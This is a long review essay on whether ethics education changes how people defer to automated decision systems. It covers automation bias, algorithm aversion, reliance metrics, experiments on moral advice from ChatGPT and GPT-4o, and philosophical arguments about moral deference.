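# Does ethics education change how people use and defer to automated decision systems?

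## What the question asks and how deference is measured

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or recommends one to a human. Courts consult risk scores, employers use programs that rank job applicants, doctors prescribe with software that flags dangerous orders, and many people now ask chatbots what to do about a quarrel or a career. In most of these settings, a person formally makes the final decision. The arrangement depends on that person noticing and rejecting bad recommendations, and ethics education seems an obvious way to prepare people to do so. Ethics education here means teaching that aims to improve moral reasoning, perception or conduct, whether it lasts one lecture or several years of professional training.

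A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers would randomly assign people to study either ethics or another subject, give both groups an automated system that sometimes errs, and compare what they do with its advice. We know of no published experiment of this kind. The available evidence comes from related work in aviation psychology, advice-taking and moral education, where researchers have used "trust", "reliance" and "deference" to mean quite different things.

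### Following, adopting, delegating

Suppose a recruiter uses a program that scores applicants. If she believes its prediction that an applicant will leave within a year, she is following factual advice, which events can prove right or wrong. If she asks the program whether it is fair to hold a career break against a parent, and accepts the answer that it is fair without seeing for herself why, that is moral deference. If she lets the program send rejections she has not read, that is delegation, because she no longer forms a judgement that the program could influence.

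People can do any one of these without the others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both adopting a wrong output and undesirable delegation as overreliance. They note that earlier research dealt mainly with domains with clear standards for judging an answer. Most of what psychologists know about reliance on machines therefore concerns factual advice, and applying it to moral advice is an inference.

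Deference also differs from trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. But people sometimes go along with a system they do not find credible. The paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but still preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk attached to a decision. A course that improved these lawyers' moral reasoning would not change that incentive.

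### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The best-known failure is automation bias, a concept that comes from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied a simulated engine emergency in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The standard definition comes from a later paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, which describes errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people make errors because they rely on a system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence.

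The errors take two forms. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong instruction despite available information that contradicts it, as the pilots did. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, measured both with 80 undergraduates who flew simulated flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although checking the instruments would have revealed each error. Over all 100 events, the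 students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. A good aid can improve overall performance while introducing new mistakes, so teaching students to distrust all automated aids would be a poor aim for any course.

People also make such errors outside cockpits and when they are not multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with prescribing unaided.

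What the person knew at the time also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the user never consults the accessible evidence against the system, and strong automation bias when the user has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. The experiment did not control for confidence, so some experts may have yielded because they were unsure of their own estimates, which could be sensible if the tool has a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds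 what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. The distinction matters for teaching because people who never look at the evidence need the habit of checking it, while people who look and still yield need a reason, or the courage, to give their own judgement more weight.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer forecasting how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for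 all ten paid forecasts. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform, and therefore seen it err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Rejecting the model reduces accuracy and earnings. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

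Their participants handed over all ten forecasts or none, so the measure captures delegation but not whether a person would have caught one particular bad forecast. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a different measure and got a different result. In their six experiments, lay people adhered more closely to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. They measured the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. Someone who first says 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People have no fixed tendency to over-trust machines or to be averse to them, and a course that corrects one of these responses may well increase the other.

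### Counting right and wrong reliance

To tell whether people have become better at using automated advice or only more suspicious of it, a researcher has to sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

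Over-reliance is the share of incorrect recommendations that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that a person rejects. Calibrated reliance means both shares are low.

An invented example shows why both matter. A system gives a caseworker 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She then takes a course and receives another 100 with the same accuracy.

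| Invented example | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 12 | 12 |
| All recommendations followed, of 100 | 84 | 68 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 60% |

Her total reliance falls from 84 to 68, but her decisions get worse. She still catches only eight of the 20 wrong recommendations, and all 16 that she newly rejects were right. Because rejecting a yes-or-no recommendation means choosing the other answer, her correct decisions drop from 80 in 100 to 64, fewer than if she had followed every recommendation. If the course had taught her discernment instead, she might have kept following 72 right recommendations and followed only four wrong ones. She would then have made 88 correct decisions, but an evaluator who looked only at total reliance would have rated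 the course less successful, because reliance would have fallen only to 76.

Studies often report figures that cannot distinguish these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected because each measured appropriate reliance by some objective metric. Even in this group, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Some also reported how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was correct. Trust questionnaires measure appropriate reliance even less directly. Skitka's students, on average, estimated their aid's reliability at about 82%, well below its actual 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

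The two-by-two table doesn't show whether a person who followed right advice recognised that it was right or already held the same view. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before the advice appears and another after it. They can then count how often people who began right kept their answer when the system was wrong, and how often people who began wrong changed their answer when the system was right. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. They also found that 20 of the 22 relied on novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, which limits what the results imply for judges, nurses or recruiters.

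### When no answer counts as right

Each cell of the table can be filled in only if someone knows the correct answer. That works for detecting a tumour in a scan, but many of the moral questions on which people might defer have no known correct answer, such as whether a daughter should give up her job to nurse her father. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about chatbots in general. Measures of agreement and switching depend on a known correct answer, and ethical judgements and life choices lack clear benchmarks. Conversation also makes deference harder to measure, because a chatbot may argue for both options and recommend neither. If a user accepts its argument but decides against its recommendation, it is unclear whether she relied on it.

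Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes, such as whether users reached their goals and maintained their well-being. This may work for personal advice, but it only partly works for moral advice, since a man who wanted help deceiving his wife can reach his goal without harming his own well-being.

Researchers can instead choose cases in which nearly everyone would call the recommendation wrong. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) did roughly this with 260 people, who selected job applicants with the help of scores apparently produced by an algorithm. Some participants saw biased scores, which rated applicants from an ethnic minority lower than similarly qualified applicants. About 60% of this group did not report a bias when asked, although as a group they altered more scores than participants who saw unbiased ones. This design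 lets researchers study a moral question with a usable standard of error, but it leaves out the harder moral questions.

When people disagree about the right answer, an experimenter can still measure how far advice moves them, for example by the share who switch sides. Experiments on moral advice from AI commonly do this. If advice moved students less after an ethics course, the machine would have had less influence on them, but this alone would not mean that they judged better. The table also cannot detect moral deference when the advice is right, because a person who adopts a sound moral view blindly is counted in the same cell as one who understands it.

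### What a course might teach

AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work and where they fail, and it need not include any ethics. An early example is a second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students. She told one group that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors, and instructed the students to verify every directive. They averaged 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 among students given ordinary instruction, while the number of omission errors did not differ significantly. The experiment included no discussion of fairness, duty or harm. Ethics courses can also run for a year without covering how software fails.

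AI literacy and ethics teaching address different gaps. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who believes, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy, and then sees a scoring system label the applicant high-risk. He knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular gig income, like this applicant, but he defers anyway. More AI literacy would help him little because he already knows the relevant fact. A colleague who cares a great deal about fairness but doesn't know about the data problem would need AI literacy instead. Many "AI ethics" courses teach both, so if their graduates rely on machines more wisely, an evaluation has to separate the two effects before it can attribute the improvement to the ethics teaching.

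### Four components and one test

The American psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. Moral sensitivity is noticing who could be affected and what one could do. Moral judgement is working out which of these actions is right. Moral motivation is wanting to do the right thing more than one wants other things. Moral character is carrying it through, which takes persistence and practical skill. Narvaez (2017), who worked with Rest, treats the components as skills that people can learn as they progress from novice to expert.

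A recruiter whose program gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names can fail to correct the bias in four ways. She may not notice it; she may notice it and think it acceptable; she may disapprove but care more about finishing the list; or she may intend to object but back down when her manager asks why she keeps overriding the system. Better reasoning directly helps only with the second failure. Participants in the hiring experiment who missed the bias would have had to notice it before they could reason about it.

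Yet researchers have mostly measured reasoning, using the Defining Issues Test. The respondent reads short stories that contain a moral dilemma, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and says what the character should do. The respondent then rates a list of considerations by importance and ranks the top four. Some considerations appeal to personal interest, some to law and convention, and some to principles on which a fair society could rest. In the classic scoring, the four ranked considerations earn four, three, two and one points, and the score is the percentage of all points that went to principled considerations. Five dilemmas give 50 points in total, so a person who gives 20 of them to principled considerations scores 40. The respondent's view of what the character should do does not count toward the score.

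*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) revised the Defining Issues Test after more than 25 years of use, with updated dilemmas, a shorter questionnaire, a new scoring formula, and a way to screen out unreliable answers that excluded fewer participants. A contributor to *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development*, a discussion from NASPA, an American association for student affairs, attributes the test's dominance partly to its relatively easy format and mentions thousands of studies. In *The Defining Issues Test and the Four Component Model*, Bebeau (2002) objected that measuring judgement alone ignores other important aspects of moral functioning, and pointed to validated measures of them. A higher score after an ethics course is therefore evidence about how people weigh considerations already listed for them, but not evidence that they would have noticed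 the problem unprompted or overridden a machine.

### From the classroom to the decision

The hope placed in ethics education therefore depends on four claims all being true. A course has to change how people reason. That change has to transfer, meaning that people use what they learned in class in a different task or setting. In this case, they have to apply what they learned from written dilemmas to a recommendation on a screen. They then have to act on that reasoning under pressure, when the queue of cases is long and the system has been right all morning. And the teaching has to reach enough people while they still make the decisions.

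Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, and the effect can shrink at each step. As a hypothetical example, if half of all students reasoned better after a course, half of those applied that reasoning to machine advice, and half of those acted on it under pressure, one student in eight would behave differently. A course might also change behaviour by training people to notice problems and check advice, without changing their Defining Issues Test scores. A disappointing result on the test would therefore not be enough to show that the course had no effect on behaviour.

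## How people respond to moral advice from AI

Since the first months of ChatGPT, psychologists have studied how people respond to moral advice from AI, mostly by describing a dilemma, showing participants a recommendation and asking what the character in the story should do. Few of these dilemmas have an agreed answer, so the results show how much the advice influences people but not how often it misleads them.

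### The same advice from a machine or a person

The early work used a philosophical puzzle called the trolley problem. In the bridge version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, in several wordings soon after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then showed its answers to 767 participants, according to the research institute bidt.

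The same team repeated the results for the bridge dilemma in a later paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger if ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 25% if ChatGPT had advised against it. Among other participants, who read the same advice as the words of a moral adviser with no mention of ChatGPT, the figures were 72% and 17%.

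ChatGPT's answers have changed since then. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning it leaned more toward harming one person for a greater total benefit. Krügel and colleagues later found that ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. The earlier experiment is now mainly useful as evidence about the people who read the advice.

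In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) chose dilemmas that a person might really take to a chatbot, rather than unlikely ones such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the altruistic one. In the first of three studies, 189 adults in the UK read either only selfish or only altruistic advice on six such dilemmas. The researchers told some participants that GPT-4o had written the advice and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from selfish to altruistic.

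Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice, and attributing the advice to a philosopher or to GPT-4o made no significant difference. But they rated the philosopher as more reliable than GPT-4o, at 57.6 against 51.1 out of 100, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. They gave the selfish advice an average quality rating of 39, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Because every participant received advice, there was no unaided group to show how much of the 13-point difference came from the selfish advice.

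In a University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) compared human and AI advice in four further studies and found no meaningful difference in influence. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice on the same dilemma, participants went by what the advice recommended and how helpful they found it, not by who gave it. In dilemmas about sacrificing lives, advice to respect a moral rule reliably increased rule-based choices, while advice to save the greater number had little effect. This fits poorly with the bridge experiment, in which most people who read advice to push thought pushing was right. One dilemma is a weak basis for estimating how strongly people respond to moral advice in general.

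### After the adviser has talked nonsense

People usually discount a source that has just been wrong, as they did with the statistical model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Landes and colleagues looked for the same reaction to moral advice in their second study, with 490 participants. Each person first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, mixed in with filler questions. The researchers then introduced "AdviceAI", which they presented as an experimental chatbot but was actually GPT-4o with special instructions, and invited participants to ask it about problems someone might face.

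AdviceAI gave some participants useful answers and the rest useless ones. One person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share was told that the group should perform interpretive dance every day and keep several kinds of potted plant. After a third answer of the same quality, this time to a filler dilemma, participants returned to the laptop or car dilemma. They read a passage from the first study, presented as new advice from AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again.

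Participants could tell when AdviceAI's earlier answers were useless, rating them −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful ones. Yet the quality of those answers had no detectable effect on how far the final advice moved participants. Their own answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, but this figure counts movement away from the advice as well as towards it. The net movement, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model, was smaller. Selfish advice moved participants' answers about 18 points towards the selfish end whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them towards the altruistic end by about 6 points after useful answers and 11 after useless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

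A poor reputation may still matter when people have nothing else to judge advice by. Dietvorst's participants had mainly the model's record, but participants in the AdviceAI study could read the advice itself. The final passage was always sensible, so someone who thought AdviceAI was hopeless could still find that passage convincing.

### Whether the reasons do the work

How worrying this influence is depends on why people change their minds. Someone who is persuaded by a sound argument has used her own judgement, and an ethics teacher would have little to correct. If she changes her mind because the chatbot recommended it, she has shown moral deference, whether or not that is a mistake. Experimenters can try to tell the two apart by giving people the recommendation without the argument.

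In their third study, with 663 participants, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. AdviceAI gave everyone useful answers at first and then recommended the selfish option in the final dilemma. One group read the original passage with its good reasons. A second group read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The third group read absurd reasons. It was told that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

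The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.94 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points the other way. Good reasons worked no better than none, according to the study's statistical test. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious signs of error and, if they find none, follow it because it seems good enough. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result. If they are right, people already reject some bad moral advice, but only when it is obviously wrong. Chatbots seldom give absurd reasons, so this check would catch very little bad advice in ordinary use.

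The conclusion that good reasons add nothing is less certain than it sounds. The groups given good reasons and no reasons moved a combined average of 8.4 points. They were almost equal in size, so the group given good reasons must have moved about 10 points, roughly three more than the group given none. The study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Its sample size gave it a good chance of detecting a difference of nearly nine points in the final scores, or a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25).

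A bare recommendation can also prompt people to reconsider for themselves. The neutral restatement reminded participants that the laptop would fetch $300 online and $200 from the uncle, which is the main reason to sell it online. Some of them may have reconsidered the extra $100 and decided it mattered more than they had first thought. They would have been responding to a reason, even though AdviceAI had not offered it as one. The experiment does not separate these people from those who simply followed the recommendation.

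Krügel and colleagues reached a similar result with the bridge dilemma and a larger sample. In May 2023 they recruited participants from an American online panel and kept the 1,269 who later correctly identified the adviser and the advice. Each participant read advice for or against pushing the stranger. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser.

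| Adviser and form of advice | Thought pushing right after advice to push | Thought pushing right after advice not to push | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a large effect in every row, and removing the argument did not weaken it. The differences within each column were not statistically significant. The finding is more credible because two teams reached it using very different dilemmas.

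Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, seize on any advice as a way out, and justify the choice to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT credited their adviser with less moral authority than those who believed it came from a moral adviser. But they rated the same advice as more plausible, at 4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it included an argument. On this account, people who could not point to ChatGPT's authority told themselves that its advice made sense. The ratings are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because participants gave them only after making their judgement and the paper reports no measure of how unpleasant anyone found the dilemma.

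### A study in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasons in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. The researchers, from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors give wrong answers to see whether a real participant will join them. Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In 12 of these, the experimental groups heard an answer that went against common moral opinion.

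One group heard answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from a synthesised voice, supposedly an autonomous AI working on the same task. A third group heard the voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group heard no one else's answers.

By the study's measure, people conformed significantly more to the AI when it gave reasons. The effect size was 0.80, which is usually called large, and the AI with reasons had about as much influence as the human majority. Participants gave their answers both aloud and in writing. The spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the group with human actors, but only 2.6% of the time with the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with the actors without changing their minds, but were persuaded by the AI's reasons.

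However, the paper describes its measure of conformity as the distance between a participant's answers and those predicted from the control group, and treats a small distance as high conformity. The control group had heard no advice, and the researchers had chosen advice that contradicted its typical answers, so by this description a small distance would mean that a participant had resisted the advice. The error may be only in the description. The interviews support the paper's interpretation, since several people who had heard the AI's answers without reasons dismissed it as undertrained, while some who had heard its reasons thought it knew a good deal about morality. But the published description leaves the direction of the main result in doubt.

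If reasons did increase influence in this study, it may be because the advice went against common opinion. Without a justification, such advice looks like a malfunction and would fail the "good enough" check that Landes and colleagues describe. A justification could make it look considered. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Krügel's participants accepted advice to push a stranger off a bridge, which also goes against common opinion, even though it came with no argument.

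Repetition could explain the rest. Krügel's participants saw one recommendation, which they might have attributed to something they had overlooked. Venerina's participants heard a dozen objectionable answers in one session, enough to conclude that the AI was faulty. In the AdviceAI study, earlier nonsense did not reduce the chatbot's influence, which seems to count against this explanation, but the chatbot's final advice always came with reasons. Neither Landes nor Krügel tested a recommendation without reasons from an AI that had already given bad answers, which is roughly what Venerina's participants encountered if their AI gave no reasons.

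Another difference is that Venerina's AI was a fellow participant announcing its own answers, whereas AdviceAI and ChatGPT appeared as advisers. Participants also had to state their judgements aloud to an experimenter, which may have made a ready-made justification more welcome. This study had only about 40 people in each group and an unclear measure, so it should count for less than the larger experiments, which found no significant benefit from giving reasons.

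The disagreement affects what an ethics course should teach. Many courses train students to assess arguments. That skill would help if people accept bad advice because the AI justifies it persuasively. It would help much less if people accept the advice without weighing the argument, because they would first have to learn to stop and weigh it.

### Why stated distrust gives little protection

Landes and colleagues cite several earlier studies finding that people tend to dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions when asked about it in the abstract. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, argue that acceptance depends on the machine's role. They distinguish moral decision-making, which in their experiments means defining acceptable conduct, from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that others have already set.

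In four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of compliance, for example to check the ethics of its manufacturing. They thought better of the company when it used the AI. For a bank, the average rating was 5.24 out of 7 with an AI and 4.21 with a human. Participants also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives, and a statistical analysis linked this to their better opinion of the bank. However, each participant read about only one kind of agent, so none had to choose between the two.

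In a fifth experiment, 302 American participants compared humans and AI directly. Each read about one of the two jobs at a clothing company, then marked whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decision-making. Participants clearly preferred a human to decide what was right, but they were close to indifferent about who should uphold existing rules. The result for upholding rules is weaker than the first four experiments suggest.

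Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a similar pattern when 121 people chose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. In hypothetical new tasks, participants turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices when they would only be consulting one, but in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. Earlier, when choosing whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured (40% of selections). People evidently care about reasons when they choose an adviser, even though reasons seem to do little to make advice more influential once they have read it.

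People can hold these preferences and still behave as they did in the experiments on advice. Someone who believes no machine should have the authority to settle moral questions can read a chatbot's advice and move her own answer 10 points without feeling that she has given up that authority, because she still makes the decision. In the surveys, people also had to compare a machine with a human, whereas someone alone with a dilemma and a chatbot's answer is more likely to compare that answer with having no help.

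People also fail to notice that advice has influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said that the advice had not influenced their answers, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, which carries the publisher's press release. The researchers also asked participants what they would have judged without the advice, as they explained in an interview with the University of Southern Denmark. Those judgements still differed according to which advice people had read. If participants could set the advice aside, the two groups should have given similar answers.

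Landes and colleagues saw the same lack of insight in their third study. Participants largely reported that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Those who read good reasons said more often that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers did not move significantly further than those of participants who read no reasons.

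An evaluation of an ethics course could go wrong if it relied on students' own reports of how much they trust AI or how much it influences them. In the first two studies by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted some advisers more than others, but this did not lead to detectable differences in the advisers' influence. A course that only made students trust AI less might therefore not reduce its influence on them.

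### Whether ethical literacy would help

The Krügel team has proposed education as a remedy since its first experiment. The 2023 paper recommends training in digital literacy, so that users understand what a chatbot is. The 2025 paper concludes that users need ethical literacy too. It argues that many people are so open to a chatbot's advice because they lack a firm ethical stance, and that they would naturally approach AI critically if they had one. The journal version, *Justification optional*, published in 2026, says only that ethical literacy "may" be necessary as well.

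The experiment gives some support to the claim that digital literacy is not enough. Advice influenced people about as much when they believed it came from a moral adviser rather than a chatbot, so a better understanding of chatbots would leave much of the problem unsolved. But the experiment did not test whether ethics education would help. It included no ethics teaching and did not measure how much participants knew about ethics. It also did not record what they thought about the bridge dilemma before they read the advice, so it cannot show whether people with firm views were better at resisting it.

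The study's closest measure of ethics education was a question asking participants how ethical they were compared with others. Most rated themselves as more ethical than their peers. The researchers used the answers to confirm that their experimental groups were similar, but they do not report whether participants who rated themselves as more ethical followed the advice less. Even if they did, these self-ratings would be a poor substitute for a record of ethics teaching.

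The other experiments also do not show whether people with more ethics education are harder to sway. Landes and colleagues, Venerina and colleagues, and Nyilasy and colleagues report no measure of ethics training. Wolff examined participants' wisdom and moral identity, but people can have these traits without taking an ethics course. The military cadets who took advice from a robot in *Robots in the moral loop* had received training in ethical decision-making, but the sample included only cadets, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

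Wolff's fourth study bears on the idea that people follow advice because they have no position of their own. Participants decided a set of dilemmas, received advice from a human or an AI, and then decided again. When the advice opposed their first decision, they became substantially less likely to keep it, particularly in everyday dilemmas and when they had first chosen to sacrifice one person for several. Many therefore changed their decisions despite having already taken a position. But a choice made minutes earlier in an experiment is much weaker than a conviction formed over years, and an ethics course would have to produce something closer to such a conviction for Krügel's remedy to work.

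## When deferring to a machine on a moral question is a mistake

A chatbot's advice can change what people think is right, but changing their minds is not always a mistake. Some people judge badly on their own, and a course that taught them to resist good advice would make them behave worse. We need to know when deference is a mistake before we can say what ethics education should aim at. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1990s, usually with human advisers in mind, and much of what they say also applies to machines.

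### A correct belief without understanding

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but many philosophers feel that something has gone wrong if she takes the friend's word, without any reasons, that eating meat is immoral. *A plea for moral deference* reports that philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

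Sarah McGrath finds it puzzling that trusting someone else's moral judgment seems odder than trusting a scientist about science. If some moral facts are hard to see, some people should be better at seeing them, and trusting those people should seem no odder than trusting a scientist. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* presents this as a difficulty for moral realists, who hold that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion. People who deny this can explain the oddness more easily, since on their view there are no independent facts for an expert to report. The contrast may therefore be evidence about the nature of morality, and anyone who condemns moral deference still has to explain what is wrong with it.

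Hills argues that a friend can pass on a correct moral belief but not an understanding of why it is correct. She treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong, if it is, can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. People acquire these abilities by practice, much as they learn to swim, so hearing the answer is not enough to develop them.

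A person who understands why an act is right can judge the next case without an adviser and can act for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. She thinks his act lacks moral worth because, though he may mean well, he is not responding to what makes it right. Markovits, whose reply Hills discusses, objects that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word has a good reason to take it, and that acting on moral advice can be worthy in the same way.

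### When deferring is the safer choice

Enoch (2014) takes the other side in *A defense of moral deference*. He agrees that deference is fishy, but argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of acting wrongly. If an expert is less likely to be wrong, he concludes, this duty can require a person to defer, and doing so can even be admirable. The argument is most persuasive when a mistake would harm other people, because thinking the matter through might improve the decision-maker's character but would put those people at greater risk.

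Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people often take moral advice without seeming odd. In one of her examples, a couple want to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, but cannot tell whether this is fair, so they ask a friend. They have reason to trust her judgement over their own because they would benefit from deciding that it is fair. Sometimes the adviser is better at drawing a particular distinction. Just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a novice misses, a student from a minority group may recognise that a joke is racist when her white friends think it merely tasteless.

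Sliwa thinks that something other than deference is wrong in the disturbing examples. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so the answer depends on which friend one asks, and a single opinion is weak evidence on any controversial question, moral or not. And some people who ask for moral advice really want someone to blame if things go wrong.

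Hills discusses Peter, a character from a paper by Karen Jones, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and often cannot see the reasons women give him. Hills concedes that some people with poor judgement would do better to do as they are told, although a virtuous person would rarely decide that way. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her view, argues that even if understanding is better than a merely correct belief, people would not necessarily understand more by ignoring reliable advice.

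### A benefits officer and a fraud flag

An invented case shows how much of each argument still holds when the adviser is a machine. A program at a benefits agency flags a claimant as a likely fraud. She is a cleaner whose bank deposits vary from month to month. The program recommends suspending her housing payments while she is investigated, and an officer has to approve or reject the suspension.

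The recommendation combines a prediction that the cleaner has hidden income with a moral judgement that it is fair to stop her rent money before anyone has spoken to her. The officer can rely on the prediction as she would on any factual advice, to the extent that investigators have confirmed the program's earlier flags. That record doesn't show that stopping the money is fair, because a program could predict fraud very well and still recommend a measure that is cruel to the people it flags by mistake.

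Hills's argument applies to the moral judgement. If the officer relies on the program's recommendation to conclude that the suspension is fair, she may be right, but she cannot explain to the cleaner why it is fair. She will also find it hard to notice when a suspension would be unfair, for instance because the next claimant has a newborn baby and is already behind on the rent. This difficulty matters more for an officer who handles hundreds of cases than for a couple with one wedding to plan.

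Suppose an audit has found that this officer suspends claimants with foreign names more often than other claimants on the same evidence. The agency gives her a chatbot, which advises her to hear every claimant before suspending anyone. Here Enoch and Sliwa have the better argument. The officer should follow the advice even when she feels sure that the cleaner is lying and cannot see what a conversation would add, because the audit gives her a reason to distrust her certainty.

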